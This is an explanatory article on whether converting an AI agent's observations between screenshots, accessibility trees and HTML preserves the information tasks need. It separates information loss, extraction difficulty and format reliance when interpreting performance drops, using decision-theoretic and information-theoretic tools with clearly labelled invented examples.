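# Do format and modality swaps preserve task information? A confound in measuring what AI agents rely on

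## What does a reliance metric measure, and how can lost information distort it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as a website, a desktop or a code repository, through software that passes it information and carries out its commands. The software can present the same environment in many forms, such as a picture of a web page or text that lists the page's contents. To test whether an agent has learned a task or has only learned to do it in the form it trained on, researchers often change the form and measure how far performance falls.

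But a change of form can also lower performance in other ways. It can drop a fact that the task needs, which makes every agent do worse, whatever its training. Or it can keep every fact but make some harder to find. From the scores alone, researchers can't tell either effect from the drop they set out to measure.

### The agent loop and what researchers can swap

Agents work in a cycle. The model receives an observation, which is the information it gets about the environment at one step. It chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives a new observation. Anthropic calls this the "agent loop" in its developer guide, *Computer use tool*. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for screens. The model returns a list of actions, and the developer's application runs them in order, captures the updated screen and sends it back. This repeats until the model returns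 no more actions.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version in a study of agents that learned from recordings of other agents at work. At each round, the model receives a description of the environment, the task, the observations so far and a list of available actions, with each action's name, what it does and how to call it. The model writes its choice as text, and the environment executes that text if it is a valid call. When the task is solved or the rounds run out, the environment scores the whole run, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent's success rate is its average score over many tasks.

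The software around the model is its harness, and whoever builds the harness decides most of what the model receives. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) splits the harness into five parts and makes three versions of each. The parts are the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the observations, the history the model keeps, and the workflow, such as a rule that the agent must plan before it acts. A tool with a plain name like execute_bash gets a related alias in one version and a meaningless identifier in another. Tool output comes back raw or wrapped in XML-style metadata. The history is either kept in full or reduced to a summary plus the last few turns. Combining the versions gives 243 possible harnesses for the same tasks.

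An agent that operates websites or desktops can receive its observation as a screenshot, as HTML (the code from which a browser builds the page), or as an accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a structured description of the screen that browsers and operating systems provide for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a paper on web agents, prints part of such a tree for the back office of an online shop. The page appears there as a numbered list without colours, with a link named "SALES", a heading named "Dashboard", and a button named "All Store Views" with a note that it opens a menu.

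Developers routinely choose among these forms. OpenAI offers one set of tools for screenshots with mouse and keyboard, and another for page text and controls. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks on several platforms, supports screenshots, trees or both. Its main experiments use screenshots alone because some applications supply an incomplete tree or none.

A format swap changes how an observation, a prompt or a tool description is written without changing the task. A format swap between text and image is also a modality swap.

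### Why anyone measures reliance

If every training environment uses one format, the agent may learn the task, or it may learn habits that work only in that format, and nothing in training favors learning the task. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) argues that, on a fixed interface, an agent that reads the tool descriptions makes the same calls and earns the same reward as one that relies on a tool's familiar name or its place in the list.

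The difference shows when the interface changes. Tajdini and colleagues tested AgentLM-7B, a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned on recorded agent runs, on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent acts through two commands, search and click. When they renamed the commands find and press, the model's average reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. They point out that such changes are common in real use, since companies combine tools from different servers and revise the tools' descriptions.

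People who train commercial agents describe the same worry. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) lists three habits that its coding agents can pick up from a single harness. An agent can become so used to one tool-call format that more of its calls fail to parse under another. It can depend on the order in which the harness strings the history together. It can also rely on the harness's cues for when to reflect and when to stop, and fail to plan without them. The report gives no figures for these habits, so the list is best read as practitioners' experience. Another developer's report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), contains a similar warning and describes deliberately varying the harnesses used in training.

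Bai and colleagues do have numbers, and theirs are probably the clearest demonstration that a score on the original format can't settle the matter. They trained two copies of the same 30-billion-parameter model, one in a single harness and the other in 18. On the original harness the two copies solved 59.82% and 59.63% of a set of office-style computer tasks, which is a tie for practical purposes. On 18 harnesses that neither had met, the copy with one training harness fell to 48.12% and the copy with varied training scored 58.60%. Both copies faced the same unfamiliar harnesses, so any fact that those harnesses withheld was missing for both. That makes the gap between the copies better evidence of reliance than either fall alone. (The second copy did have some advantage: it had practised with every version of every part, only in other combinations.)

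### The simplest metric and its three causes

A reliance metric is a number meant to show how far an agent's behaviour depends on a particular format. The simplest one is the raw drop:

raw drop = success before the swap − success after the swap

An agent that solves 80% of its tasks before a format change and 60% after has a raw drop of 20 points. Gu and colleagues use this difference in PIPE, their test that renames actions but keeps the tasks the same. They interpret a large drop as a sign that the agent depends on the old wording. This interpretation seems natural because only the format has changed.

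But even if only the format changed, we can't conclude that the agent relies on the format without also assuming that a different agent could do equally well with either format. That assumption can fail in two ways, so reliance is one of three possible causes of a drop in performance.

Information loss means the new format leaves out something the task needs. This lowers the best performance any agent could reach, and training cannot restore it.

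Extraction difficulty means that the fact is still there but agents in general find it harder to use. It may be in the middle of several thousand words of page text, or in a tiny icon on a crowded screen. Adding detail can make extraction harder. *Thinking vs. Doing* compares a rich accessibility tree with a simple one. The rich tree contains more information about each element, but it is so much longer that training an agent on it is harder.

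The metric is supposed to capture format reliance, which is the part of the performance drop that occurs because the agent's habits fit the old format. This excludes any drop that occurs because the swap removed information or made the task harder for everyone.

It matters whether an agent is relying on format or missing information, because the two problems need different fixes. Varied training may fix format reliance, but it doesn't help an agent that never receives the fact it needs.

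### A drop with no reliance in it

In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 tasks on a website that manages orders. In 30 tasks, the instruction refers to the colour of table rows ("cancel the orders shown in red"), and nothing else on the page identifies those rows. The other 70 don't involve colour. An agent working from screenshots solves 80% of each group. The researchers then replace the screenshots with the accessibility tree, which contains the text of every row but not its colour.

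| Invented tasks | Solved from screenshots | Solved from the accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| 30 that depend on row colour | 24 | 0 |
| 70 that do not | 56 | 56 |
| All 100 | 80 | 56 |

The raw drop is 24 points, but none of it is format reliance, because the agent did exactly as well as before wherever the tree contained what the task needed. (Assuming zero success on the other tasks is a simplification, since an agent might cancel the right orders by luck.) Suppose another agent attempts 100 tasks that never involve colour. It also drops from 80 to 56, because it learned to find buttons by how they look and never learned to read a list of them. All 24 points of its drop are reliance.

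The metric is also misleading here when used to compare agents. A stronger agent that solves 90% of both kinds of task from screenshots loses all 27 of the colour tasks it used to solve, so its raw drop is 27. A weak agent that solves 30% of both kinds has only 9 colour tasks to lose. Ranking the three agents by raw drop would make the most capable agent appear the most reliant and the least capable one the most robust. Dividing each drop by the agent's starting score gives 30% for all three, but this is just the share of tasks that need colour, which is a property of the benchmark and not of the agents.

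In practice, a drop seldom has a single cause. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,910 short tasks with web controls such as date pickers and sliders. In one condition, the model received a screenshot and the text of the accessibility tree, and it acted by naming an element's ID. In another, it received only the screenshot and acted by giving click coordinates. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini solved 83.1% of the tasks in the first condition and 48.9% in the second, a raw drop of 34.2 points.

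Missing information is unlikely to explain much of GPT-5 mini's drop. A human operator had completed every task on the rendered page before the task entered the benchmark, so the screen showed what a person needed, although the person watched a live page and the model got still images without a visible cursor. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 improved under the same swap, from 81.5% to 83.8%. The rest of GPT-5 mini's drop comes from some mixture of reliance on structured text, trouble reading small controls in an image, and trouble aiming. Aiming is a separate complication because the swap changed how the model acts as well as what it receives.

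It is also hard to treat such a drop as a trait of the agent, because it can depend on which pages are tested. On pages without clutter, GPT-5.4 did 4.5 points better from the screenshot alone than with the tree, but on pages with medium clutter it did 9.7 points worse. The model's training was the same in both cases, so a researcher would have found "reliance" on the tree only by testing the cluttered pages.

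### Reliance that a helpful conversion hides

A conversion can also add information, and the metric then understates reliance. In another invented case, an agent trained on screenshots solves 80 of 100 tasks. The researchers convert each page to text and give every control an explicit label, such as "button: Apply filters". Because of habits it learned from screenshots, the agent now fails 15 tasks that it used to solve. But the labels spare it from guessing where to click, so it solves 15 tasks that it used to fail. Success stays at 80, so the raw drop is zero and the agent appears not to rely on screenshots.

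Hints of this kind can raise success substantially. Guan and colleagues also tested screenshots with a numbered label on each element that the agent could click or type into. Compared with plain screenshots, the labels raised GPT-5 mini's success by 29.6 points, enough to hide a large amount of reliance, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 6.8 points. Guan and colleagues suggest that the labels add clutter and an extra step for a model that already handles plain images well. That may be right, but a habit of working from plain screenshots would produce the same drop.

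Replacing screenshots with accessibility trees often raises agents' scores. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in healthcare, agents generally did better with trees than with screenshots alone. In *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a paper on shortening these trees, the plain text version of the tree does not separate a pop-up dialog from the page behind it, so agents may try to use controls that the dialog blocks. Despite this lost information, agents succeeded substantially more often with the tree than with screenshots, where they tended to click in slightly the wrong place. In both studies, the raw drop in score from screenshot to tree would be negative, however much the agents relied on screenshots.

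*OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how efficiently agents use computers, notes in passing that an accessibility tree can include hidden elements as well as visible ones. A text version may therefore contain facts that no screenshot shows, possibly including the answer. Guan and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the target values out of the page text, the HTML attributes and the tree, and by removing the attributes that programmers add for automated tests.

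With gains in the picture, the raw drop is something like this:

raw drop ≈ information loss + extraction difficulty + format reliance − gains from added help

The terms can interact, so the equation is a way to keep track of them, not a law. The colour example gives 24 + 0 + 0 − 0, and the labelled-button example gives 0 + 0 + 15 − 15. A study that records only success before and after has one equation and four unknowns. Results for single tasks show how much opposite effects can cancel out in a total. In ComponentBench's results, averaged across models, 123 tasks were passed reliably with the tree but mostly failed with the screenshot alone, and the reverse was true for 52 tasks.

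## When does a swap preserve the information a task needs?

A swap preserves task information if the best possible agent would succeed as often after it as before. Nobody can run that agent, so researchers usually work out what an agent could achieve with a given view of its environment by using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information.

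### Acting on an incomplete view

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain the model with a robot that finds its way around an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, and it sometimes moves too far. A POMDP has six parts:

- The states are all the ways the world can be. On a website that manages orders, a state includes every order, its status and the page now open.
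- The actions are the things the agent can do, such as clicking or typing.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state, for each current state and action.
- The reward function gives the score for taking an action in a state.
- The observations are all the things the agent might see.
- The observation function gives the probability of each observation, for each action and the state it leads to.

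Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version for web agents in *Read More, Think More*. Each action has only one result, each state produces only one observation, and the reward comes at the end of the run. In these terms, a format swap replaces the observation function and leaves the other functions unchanged.

An agent can go wrong when two states produce the same observation but need different actions. As Kaelbling and colleagues note, an agent that acts only on its latest observation has to treat all places that look identical in the same way. If it should turn left in one place and right in the other, it will be wrong in at least one of them. Choosing at random only spreads the errors across both places.

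Memory can help an agent distinguish between states that look the same. In one of their examples, a robot stands in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three, and each move goes the right way 90% of the time. If it remembers trying to move east twice without reaching the goal, it can be about 74% sure that it is in the last square.

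An agent's view includes whatever history the harness keeps. When Enomoto and colleagues gave agents the four previous observations as well as the current one, the success rate of GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort rose from 55.8% to 58.8%. The success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small reasoning budget rose from 28.5% to 39.4%.

The best attainable success with format A, written V*(A), is the highest average success that any rule for choosing actions could reach, given the tasks, the available actions, the history and the step limit.

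The definition allows any rule, including one that memorises the answers. If a benchmark page always shows orders 17 and 42 in red, a rule that cancels orders 17 and 42 succeeds without seeing any colours. The definition is therefore useful only if the tasks vary enough that such rules fail. WorkArena, the set of workplace tasks that Enomoto and colleagues used, has ten variants of each of its 33 task types.

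### Lossless, task-sufficient and recoverable

People who say that a conversion "keeps the information" can mean at least three different things.

A conversion is lossless if someone could rebuild the original observation from the new one. For example, replacing XML tags with indentation is lossless if every name, attribute and level of nesting is kept. Losslessness is a stricter standard than most experiments need. A text version of a web page that drops the font is not lossless, even if no task depends on the font.

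A conversion is task-sufficient if it leaves the best attainable success unchanged. This is similar to the idea of a sufficient statistic. The textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (2006) gives the example of flipping a coin with an unknown bias. The number of heads contains everything the flips reveal about the bias, even though it doesn't preserve their order. The order would matter if the question were whether the first flip was heads, so sufficiency depends on the question. Similarly, an accessibility tree without colours is sufficient for tasks that never mention colour, but not for "cancel the orders shown in red".

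A missing fact is recoverable if the agent can get it by acting, for example by scrolling, hovering over an element or making another tool call. A POMDP does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nearly every action does both. Their example is a robot that stops to ask for directions and therefore arrives later.

The delay can decide whether the agent succeeds. Enomoto and colleagues stop each run after 15 steps and count unfinished tasks as failures. Suppose that a task takes six steps from a screenshot, and that a text version shows an order's status only when the agent hovers over its row. The agent can finish if it has five rows to check, which takes 11 steps, but not if it has twelve, which takes 18, even though every fact is available to it. A conversion that hides a recoverable fact is therefore task-sufficient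 only if the step limit allows the extra steps needed to recover it. The new format also has to include what the action reveals. If a tooltip appears on the screen but isn't in the tree, an agent that reads the tree learns nothing by hovering.

### Comparing formats with two possible states

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of data is at least as good as another for every purpose. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, treats an "experiment" as any procedure whose results have a known probability distribution in each possible state of the world. A format fits this description. He compares experiments in two ways:

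- One experiment is *more informative* than another if, whatever actions are available and whatever mistakes cost, a decision-maker can attain with it any expected losses attainable with the other.
- One experiment is *sufficient* for another if someone who has its result, but doesn't know the state, can use that result to simulate the other experiment. The simulation may involve chance.

Later writers, such as those of *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017), call the simulated experiment a garbling of the original.

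Sufficiency makes an experiment more informative because anyone who can simulate the other experiment can then follow whatever rule works best with it. Blackwell proved the converse, which is harder, for two possible states and left the general case open. Two years later, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he reported that Sherman and Stein had proved the two comparisons equivalent for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and he removed that restriction. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) restates the theorem in terms of the highest expected utility a decision-maker can reach. This maximum is the V* of this section when utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

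In a hypothetical example, a page lists two orders, one of them red. Each order is equally likely to be the red one, and the agent must cancel the red order on its first attempt.

| Invented format | What the agent sees | Best attainable success | Information about which order is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The colours | 100% | 1 bit |
| Plain text | Two orders with nothing to tell them apart | 50% | 0 bits |
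| Unreliable note | A note that is beside the red order 80% of the time and beside the other 20% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Occasional label | The word "red" beside the right order 40% of the time, otherwise nothing | 70% | 0.40 bits |

Someone with the screenshot could produce any of the other formats by deleting the colours and, where necessary, making random choices. The screenshot is therefore at least as good as the others for every task about these orders. Nobody could recover the colours from the plain text.

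Whether the note or the label is better depends on the task. If the agent has to choose an order, the note is better, because it leads to the right one 80% of the time and the label only 70%. But suppose the agent may decline to act, and it gains 1 for a right cancellation and loses 10 for a wrong one. With the label, it can avoid mistakes by acting only when it sees the word "red", and it gains 0.4 on average. With the note, acting would gain 0.8 on average from right cancellations and lose 2 from wrong ones, so the agent does best to decline and gain nothing.

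Real formats are probably often like the note and the label. A screenshot and an accessibility tree can each contain facts that the other lacks. When they do, neither is a garbling of the other, and neither is more informative for every task. Researchers therefore need to specify a set of tasks before they can say whether a conversion preserves information.

Blackwell's decision-maker observes once and acts once, whereas an agent may do both dozens of times. Greenshtein's *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* (1996) extended part of the theory to sequential experiments. For format swaps, the simulation argument carries over fairly directly. If a program can compute every new observation from the old one, an agent with the old format could run that program at each step and then follow the best rule for the new format. The old format's V* must therefore be at least as high as the new format's,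 if the actions and the step limit are the same.

### What a conversion can't add

The last column of the table measures mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality, which *Elements of Information Theory* states for any three quantities X, Y and Z in which Z depends on X only through Y:

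I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

The proof takes two lines. The information that Y and Z together contain about X splits up in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

The last term, I(X; Z | Y), is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. The term I(X; Y | Z) can't be negative, so I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z). The two are equal only if Y adds nothing about X once Z is known. A lossless conversion meets that condition, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list as a basic property that one-to-one functions leave mutual information unchanged.

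For format swaps, X is the state of the page, Y is the original observation and Z is the converted one. If a captioning model writes a description from a screenshot alone, the description can't contain more information about the page than the screenshot does. This limit doesn't apply to an accessibility tree, because the browser builds the tree from the page itself, not from the screenshot. To use the inequality, one has to check what the conversion program received as input.

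Missing bits also set a minimum error rate. Suppose one of eight orders is red, each equally likely, and the text version gives no hint which, so the agent lacks three bits. By a simple form of Fano's inequality, from the same textbook, the agent must fail at least (3 − 1) / 3 of the time, or about 67%. The actual failure rate is higher, at 87.5%, because the agent can only guess.

The table shows that counting the bits a conversion keeps isn't enough to certify it. The occasional label contains more information than the unreliable note, but the agent does worse with the label. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* makes the general point that a format that is better in Blackwell's sense always has at least as much mutual information, but a format with more mutual information isn't necessarily better.

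### A fact can be present and unusable

All of this assumes a reader with unlimited ability. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use the example of encrypted messages to show the problem with this assumption. Encrypted messages contain as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are close to useless to any real reader.

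Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set of models, which they write as a script 𝒱. (This has nothing to do with the V for success.) Let Y be what the models try to predict and X what they receive. The usable information, or 𝒱-information, is

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

H_𝒱(Y | X) is the average prediction error, in bits, of the model in the set that best predicts Y from X. The error on each case is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. H_𝒱(Y) is the same quantity when the models receive an empty input. If the set contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

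In the example with two orders, a model with no input can only give each order a probability of 0.5, which is an error of 1 bit. Suppose the best model in the set gives the red order a probability of 0.9 when it reads a clear text label. Its error is then 0.15 bits, so the label provides 0.85 bits of usable information. If someone encrypts the label, the best model again gives each order a probability of 0.5, and the usable information is zero, although the mutual information is still 1 bit.

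Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, says there is no violation. The disagreement seems to be only about wording. Decrypting a message increases usable information because it makes existing information easier to use, but it adds no mutual information, which is the quantity the inequality limits.

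Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the measure into a practical test of how hard a dataset is for a given kind of model. They trained one copy of the model with the inputs and another with blank inputs, then compared the two on examples neither had seen. They also altered the inputs, which amounts to a small format swap, and repeated the measurement. This was how they found that word order matters little to the difficulty of a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, even though the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

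For web agents, the effect of a format swap can depend heavily on the model. Enomoto and colleagues compared accessibility trees with HTML that also contained layout information. The trees averaged 6,720 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) per step, and the HTML averaged 56,653. With HTML, GPT-5.1's score rose from 55.8% to 73.3%, while the score of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. Both models had the same tasks and formats, so a difference in what the formats contain can't by itself explain why one improved and the other got worse. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that the stronger model used the layout information, for instance to tell which elements covered others, while the weaker one had trouble with the long input and more often named elements that didn't exist.

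Even a change in how the same content is written can sharply reduce a model's success rate. When gpt-oss-20b received the HTML with indentation instead of tags, its success rate fell from 27.6% to 14.8%. If that conversion was lossless or nearly so, information loss explains almost none of the 12.8-point drop.

Usable information doesn't measure reliance. It is calculated using the best model in the set for each format, so every format gets a model that has learned to read it. A reliance test takes one agent, already trained on the old format, and shows it the new one. That agent can fail with a format that a similar agent would read easily after some training on it.

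### Splitting the drop

Write V(A) for the agent's success with the original format and V(B) for its success with the new one. The agent's shortfall is the distance between its own success and the best attainable:

shortfall with A = V*(A) − V(A)

shortfall with B = V*(B) − V(B)

The agent's success is therefore the best attainable minus the shortfall. If we write V(A) and V(B) in this way and subtract, the raw drop becomes

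V(A) − V(B) = [V*(A) − V*(B)] + [(V*(B) − V(B)) − (V*(A) − V(A))]

The left-hand bracket is the information loss, and the right-hand one is the change in the agent's shortfall. This equation is not a published result. It is true of any four numbers, so it can't be evidence for anything, but it shows what a researcher has to find out before attributing a drop to reliance.

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 tasks depended on row colour, and the agent went from 80 solved tasks to 56. Assume that a perfect agent could solve all 100 from screenshots and exactly 70 from the tree. The information loss is 30. The agent's shortfall was 20 with screenshots and is 14 with the tree, a change of −6. Together they give the raw drop of 24. The −6 comes from the six colour tasks that the agent already failed with screenshots, since it couldn't lose those again. (The first tally of this example put the loss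 at 24 because it counted only the tasks that this agent lost.)

Here is the same calculation for all four agents from the earlier examples.

| Invented agent | V(A) | V(B) | Raw drop | Information loss | Change in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling agent, 30 colour tasks | 80 | 56 | 24 | 30 | 14 − 20 = −6 |
| Strong agent, 30 colour tasks | 90 | 63 | 27 | 30 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| Weak agent, 30 colour tasks | 30 | 21 | 9 | 30 | 49 − 70 = −21 |
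| Agent that never learned to read lists, no colour tasks | 80 | 56 | 24 | 0 | 44 − 20 = 24 |

The information loss is now the same for the three agents that faced the colour tasks, because it depends only on the formats and the tasks. But the change in shortfall still varies from −3 to −21, even though none of these agents relies on screenshots. So if we subtract the information loss from the change in shortfall, the remainder does not measure reliance. It is safer to drop the colour tasks and compare the agents on the other 70, where the information loss and the change in shortfall are both zero for all three.

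In real experiments, V* is also unknown. If a person can complete a task using only the new format and the agent's own actions, the format contains enough information for that task. If researchers find two states that look the same in the new format but need different actions, they have found a limit on V*(B). Between these two cases, they have to estimate V*(B), and they can't use the identity to detect a bad estimate. If they set V*(B) five points too high, the information loss comes out five points too low and the change in shortfall five points too high, so the total still matches the raw drop.

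Even when V* is known exactly, the change in shortfall mixes extraction difficulty with format reliance. The agent in the table's last row lost 24 points because it had never learned to read lists of controls. If instead the lists were so long that every agent of its size lost 24 points, whatever its training, all four numbers in the identity would be the same. To tell these cases apart, researchers need results from other agents, such as reference agents that never trained on the old format, or a copy of the agent retrained on the new format.

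### The actions have to match too

V* depends on what the agent can do as well as on what it sees. When Blackwell compares two experiments, the decision-maker has the same actions with both, but format swaps often change which actions are available. The agents Enomoto and colleagues tested act by naming an element's ID, which they read from the page text. A plain screenshot has no IDs, so an agent that gets only the screenshot usually has to give click coordinates instead, as in the ComponentBench comparison.

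Changing the actions can raise or lower V*. An agent limited to element IDs can't pick out a point on a map if the whole map is one element, however well it sees the map. An agent limited to coordinates may know from reading a tree which button to press, but it can't press it if the tree doesn't give positions. In both cases success falls even though the observation contains every fact about the page that the task mentions.

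Researchers can match the actions by putting numbered labels on the screenshot or adding positions to the tree. But either change adds something new to the observation, and in ComponentBench the labels alone changed scores.

Another option is to compare only formats that allow the same actions. Enomoto and colleagues did this when they added screenshots to the accessibility tree and let the agents keep using IDs. GPT-5.1 gained 3.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.2. Their comparison of trees with HTML also used IDs throughout, but gpt-oss-20b named IDs that weren't on the page much more often with HTML. The same actions were available in both formats but were harder for the model to use correctly with HTML, and those errors count towards its shortfall.

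## What do accessibility trees, HTML and screenshots each leave out?

A screenshot, an HTML export and an accessibility tree taken from the same page at the same moment contain different information. The browser produces them at different stages and for different readers, and the harness often cuts them down before the model receives them. Any of these stages can remove a fact that a task needs.

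### How a harness gets each format

A browser turns the HTML it receives into the document object model (DOM), an internal structure that contains every element of the page. Scripts then change the DOM, for instance by adding rows to a table after the page has loaded. The browser also reads style rules, written in CSS, which set colours, sizes, positions and the order in which elements overlap. It uses the DOM and these rules to paint the visible part of the page.

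To give an agent HTML, the harness writes out the current DOM as text. This text includes the tags, attributes and words, but often leaves out the style rules, which may be in separate files. It can also miss what a user has typed into a field, because the browser stores typed text separately from the attribute that holds the field's original value. Harnesses differ in how much of this missing information they add. Enomoto and colleagues, for example, included each element's z-index in the HTML they gave their agents, a number that helps determine which of two overlapping elements is on top.

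The accessibility tree is much shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents*, which draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, Vardanyan (2025) explains that the browser drops decorative markup, matches labels to controls, and keeps each element's role, label, description and focus state. In one of his examples, a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the tree.

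Vardanyan writes that the short accessibility tree version of the form preserves everything the agent needs, which is true for typing a weight into the box. But it differs slightly from what a person sees. The form shows the prompt "Your answer", which the tree omits because the developer hid it from screen readers. The form also marks the field with an asterisk, where the tree has the words "Required question".

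On a desktop, the accessibility tree comes from the operating system. *Spider2-V* (2024), a benchmark of data-science and engineering work, reads the tree through an accessibility library and converts it to XML that lists each element's name, type, status, text, coordinates and size. Vardanyan's web tree has no coordinates, so whether an accessibility tree leaves out position depends on which tree the researcher used.

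A screenshot shows only what the browser has painted, so it leaves out the options in a closed menu. It usually covers only the visible area, so it also misses the bottom of a long page. If the harness shrinks the image to fit the model's limits, small text may become unreadable.

### What pruning and cropping remove

Raw HTML is usually too long to give an agent in full. On WorkArena, a page takes between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens. A second study, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), compared 11 ways of handling this, most of which shorten the page. Some follow fixed rules. Others rank each element by its similarity to the task and the agent's previous actions, or use a second language model to choose what to keep. A ranking method can easily drop an element that matters but shares no words with the task, such as the "Next" button that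 leads to the right page of orders.

The best compromise found was a pruning program, tuned separately for each benchmark, that kept about a fifth of the HTML. With the pruned pages, the model Qwen3.5-122B retained 84% of its original success on WorkArena and 89% on WebLinx, a benchmark where the agent predicts one action at a time on recorded pages. These figures include any benefit from the shorter input, so the loss of information may have done more harm than they show.

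Trees lose content in the same way. *Thinking vs. Doing* shows its rich and simple trees for the same page. The simple tree drops the note that the "All Store Views" button opens a menu, and it doesn't mark links as links. It also omits an unlabelled link, which the rich tree lists with an empty name. An agent can discover the menu by clicking the button, but if it works from the simple tree alone, it has no number for the unlabelled link and can't click it.

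Shortening can also flatten a page, so that the text no longer shows which elements sit inside which. *Beyond Pixels* (2025), a study of ways to shrink DOM exports, found this hierarchy to be a significant feature for language models. In a table of orders with a "Delete" button in every row, for example, the nesting may be the only sign of which button belongs to which order. Shrinking need not hurt performance if it keeps such features. GPT-4o succeeded 67% of the time with the shrunken exports, compared with 65% for a screenshot baseline.

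Harnesses also differ in whether they send the tree for the whole page or only the elements in the visible area. According to the agent's prompt in *Thinking vs. Doing*, the tree sometimes has more elements than the screenshot, and the agent can select them without scrolling. Replacing that tree with a screenshot would make the agent spend extra steps on scrolling, which wouldn't happen if the harness had already cropped the tree to the visible area.

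### An inventory of losses

The table lists facts that at least one format tends to lose, each with an invented task that needs it.

| Fact | Task that needs it | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "Reply to the messages flagged in orange" | Yes | No | Only with style information |
| Overlap | "Submit the form", while a dialog covers the button | Yes | Often not | Only with style information |
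| Position | "Move the card one column to the right" | Yes | On some desktops, seldom on the web | Only with layout information |
| Drawing on a canvas | "Make the blue rectangle wider" | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Content of a photo | "Buy the mug with a cat on it" | Yes | Only if someone wrote a description | Only if someone wrote a description |
| Meaning of an unlabelled icon | "Delete the second attachment", with a bin icon | Yes | An unnamed button, or nothing | Sometimes a hint in a file or class name |
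| State of a switch, if the developer didn't declare it | "Turn off email alerts if they are on" | Yes | No | Sometimes a class name such as "active" |
| Link target | "Use the download link that leads to the maker's own site" | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Content below the visible area | "Count the unpaid invoices" | No | Yes, unless the harness crops it | Yes, unless the harness crops it |
| Options in a closed menu | "Choose the cheapest delivery" | No | Sometimes | Usually, for standard menus |
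| Label meant only for screen readers | "Archive the report", with an obscure icon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for a field | "Upload the photo in a format the form accepts" | Only if the page prints them | A few, such as "required" | Usually |

An agent can often recover what a screenshot leaves out by scrolling down, opening the menu, or submitting the form and reading the error, although each of these takes at least one step. Recovering what a tree leaves out is harder. For example, clicking can't reveal a message's colour if the tree never includes colours. Overlap is an exception, because a click on a covered button fails and some harnesses pass the error back to the agent. So two formats that each lack five facts from the table may lower the best attainable success by very different amounts.

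Vardanyan's experience supports several rows of the table. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their content on a canvas, a blank area that a script fills with pixels, so they expose no separate elements for that content. Well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons that open date pickers and menus. Some sites put a tooltip's text at the very end of the page, with nothing linking it to the field it explains. He also reports that clicks landed on background elements when the tree didn't reflect that a dialog was open on top of them. His account is evidence that such losses happen on real sites, but he gives no counts to show how often.

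*VisualWebArena* (2024) is a benchmark whose tasks depend on pictures, such as finding the post that contains a particular image. GPT-4 solved 7.25% of the tasks from text alone and 12.75% when the text also included captions of the images. Only the captions changed, so missing picture content is a good explanation for the difference. GPT-4V, which received the images themselves, solved 15.05%, but this gain is harder to interpret because the model changed too. These scores are from early 2024, and newer models do far better on most web tasks, but even a more capable agent can't find a picture that its observation leaves out.

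### How often this happens

There are few measurements of how often a screen's underlying structure differs from what it displays. The best available for phones come from CLAY, a 2022 dataset for which people re-labelled a large collection of Android screens. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.6% of the elements in the screens' structure had no valid visual counterpart, and that 37.4% of the screens had at least one such "ghost" element.

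Together the two figures imply that ghosts cluster. If they were scattered evenly and each screen had only ten elements, about two-thirds of screens would contain one. A researcher who samples screens at random will therefore mostly find clean ones, along with a minority that have many ghosts. The rates are also only half of what one would want. They count elements that are in the structure but not on the screen, and don't count visible things that the structure lacks. The labels contain errors as well, which is why Zhang and colleagues score their own tests of ghost elements only on cases that every human checker confirmed. (They also collected 225 mismatches between structure and display from live websites, some of which arose because the page changed between the two captures.)

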